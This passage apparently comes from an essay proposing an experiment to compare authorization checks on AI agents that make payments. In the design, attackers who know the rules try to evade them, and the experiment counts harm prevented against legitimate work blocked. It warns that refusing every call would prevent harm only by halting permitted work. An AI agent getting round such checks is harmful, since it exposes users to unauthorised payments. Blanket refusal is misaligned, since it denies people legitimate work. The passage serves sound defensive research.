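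| Per-action check | The same as the first group, plus a check that has the user's authenticated request and the source of each argument |
| All combined | Everything above |

In a test of live checks, people who hadn't seen the tasks would write the rules, and attackers who had seen the rules would try to get around them. Most tasks should be legitimate but include unusual payments and suppliers that change banks, so that false alarms would disrupt legitimate work. Some tasks should pass through several agents, and some approvals should end partway through a task. The researchers would count harmful actions that took effect, legitimate tasks that failed, and questions put to the user.

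If the first group did about as well as the others, Lombardo's case for assembling existing standards would be much stronger. If the chain helped mainly when several agents took part, companies could use it only for those tasks. A check could prevent all harm by refusing every call, so supporters of per-action authorization would need their group to prevent more harm than the first with similar amounts of blocked work and interruptions.

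The experiment would need about 4,700 attacked runs in each group to reliably distinguish a harm rate of 1% from one of 0.5%.
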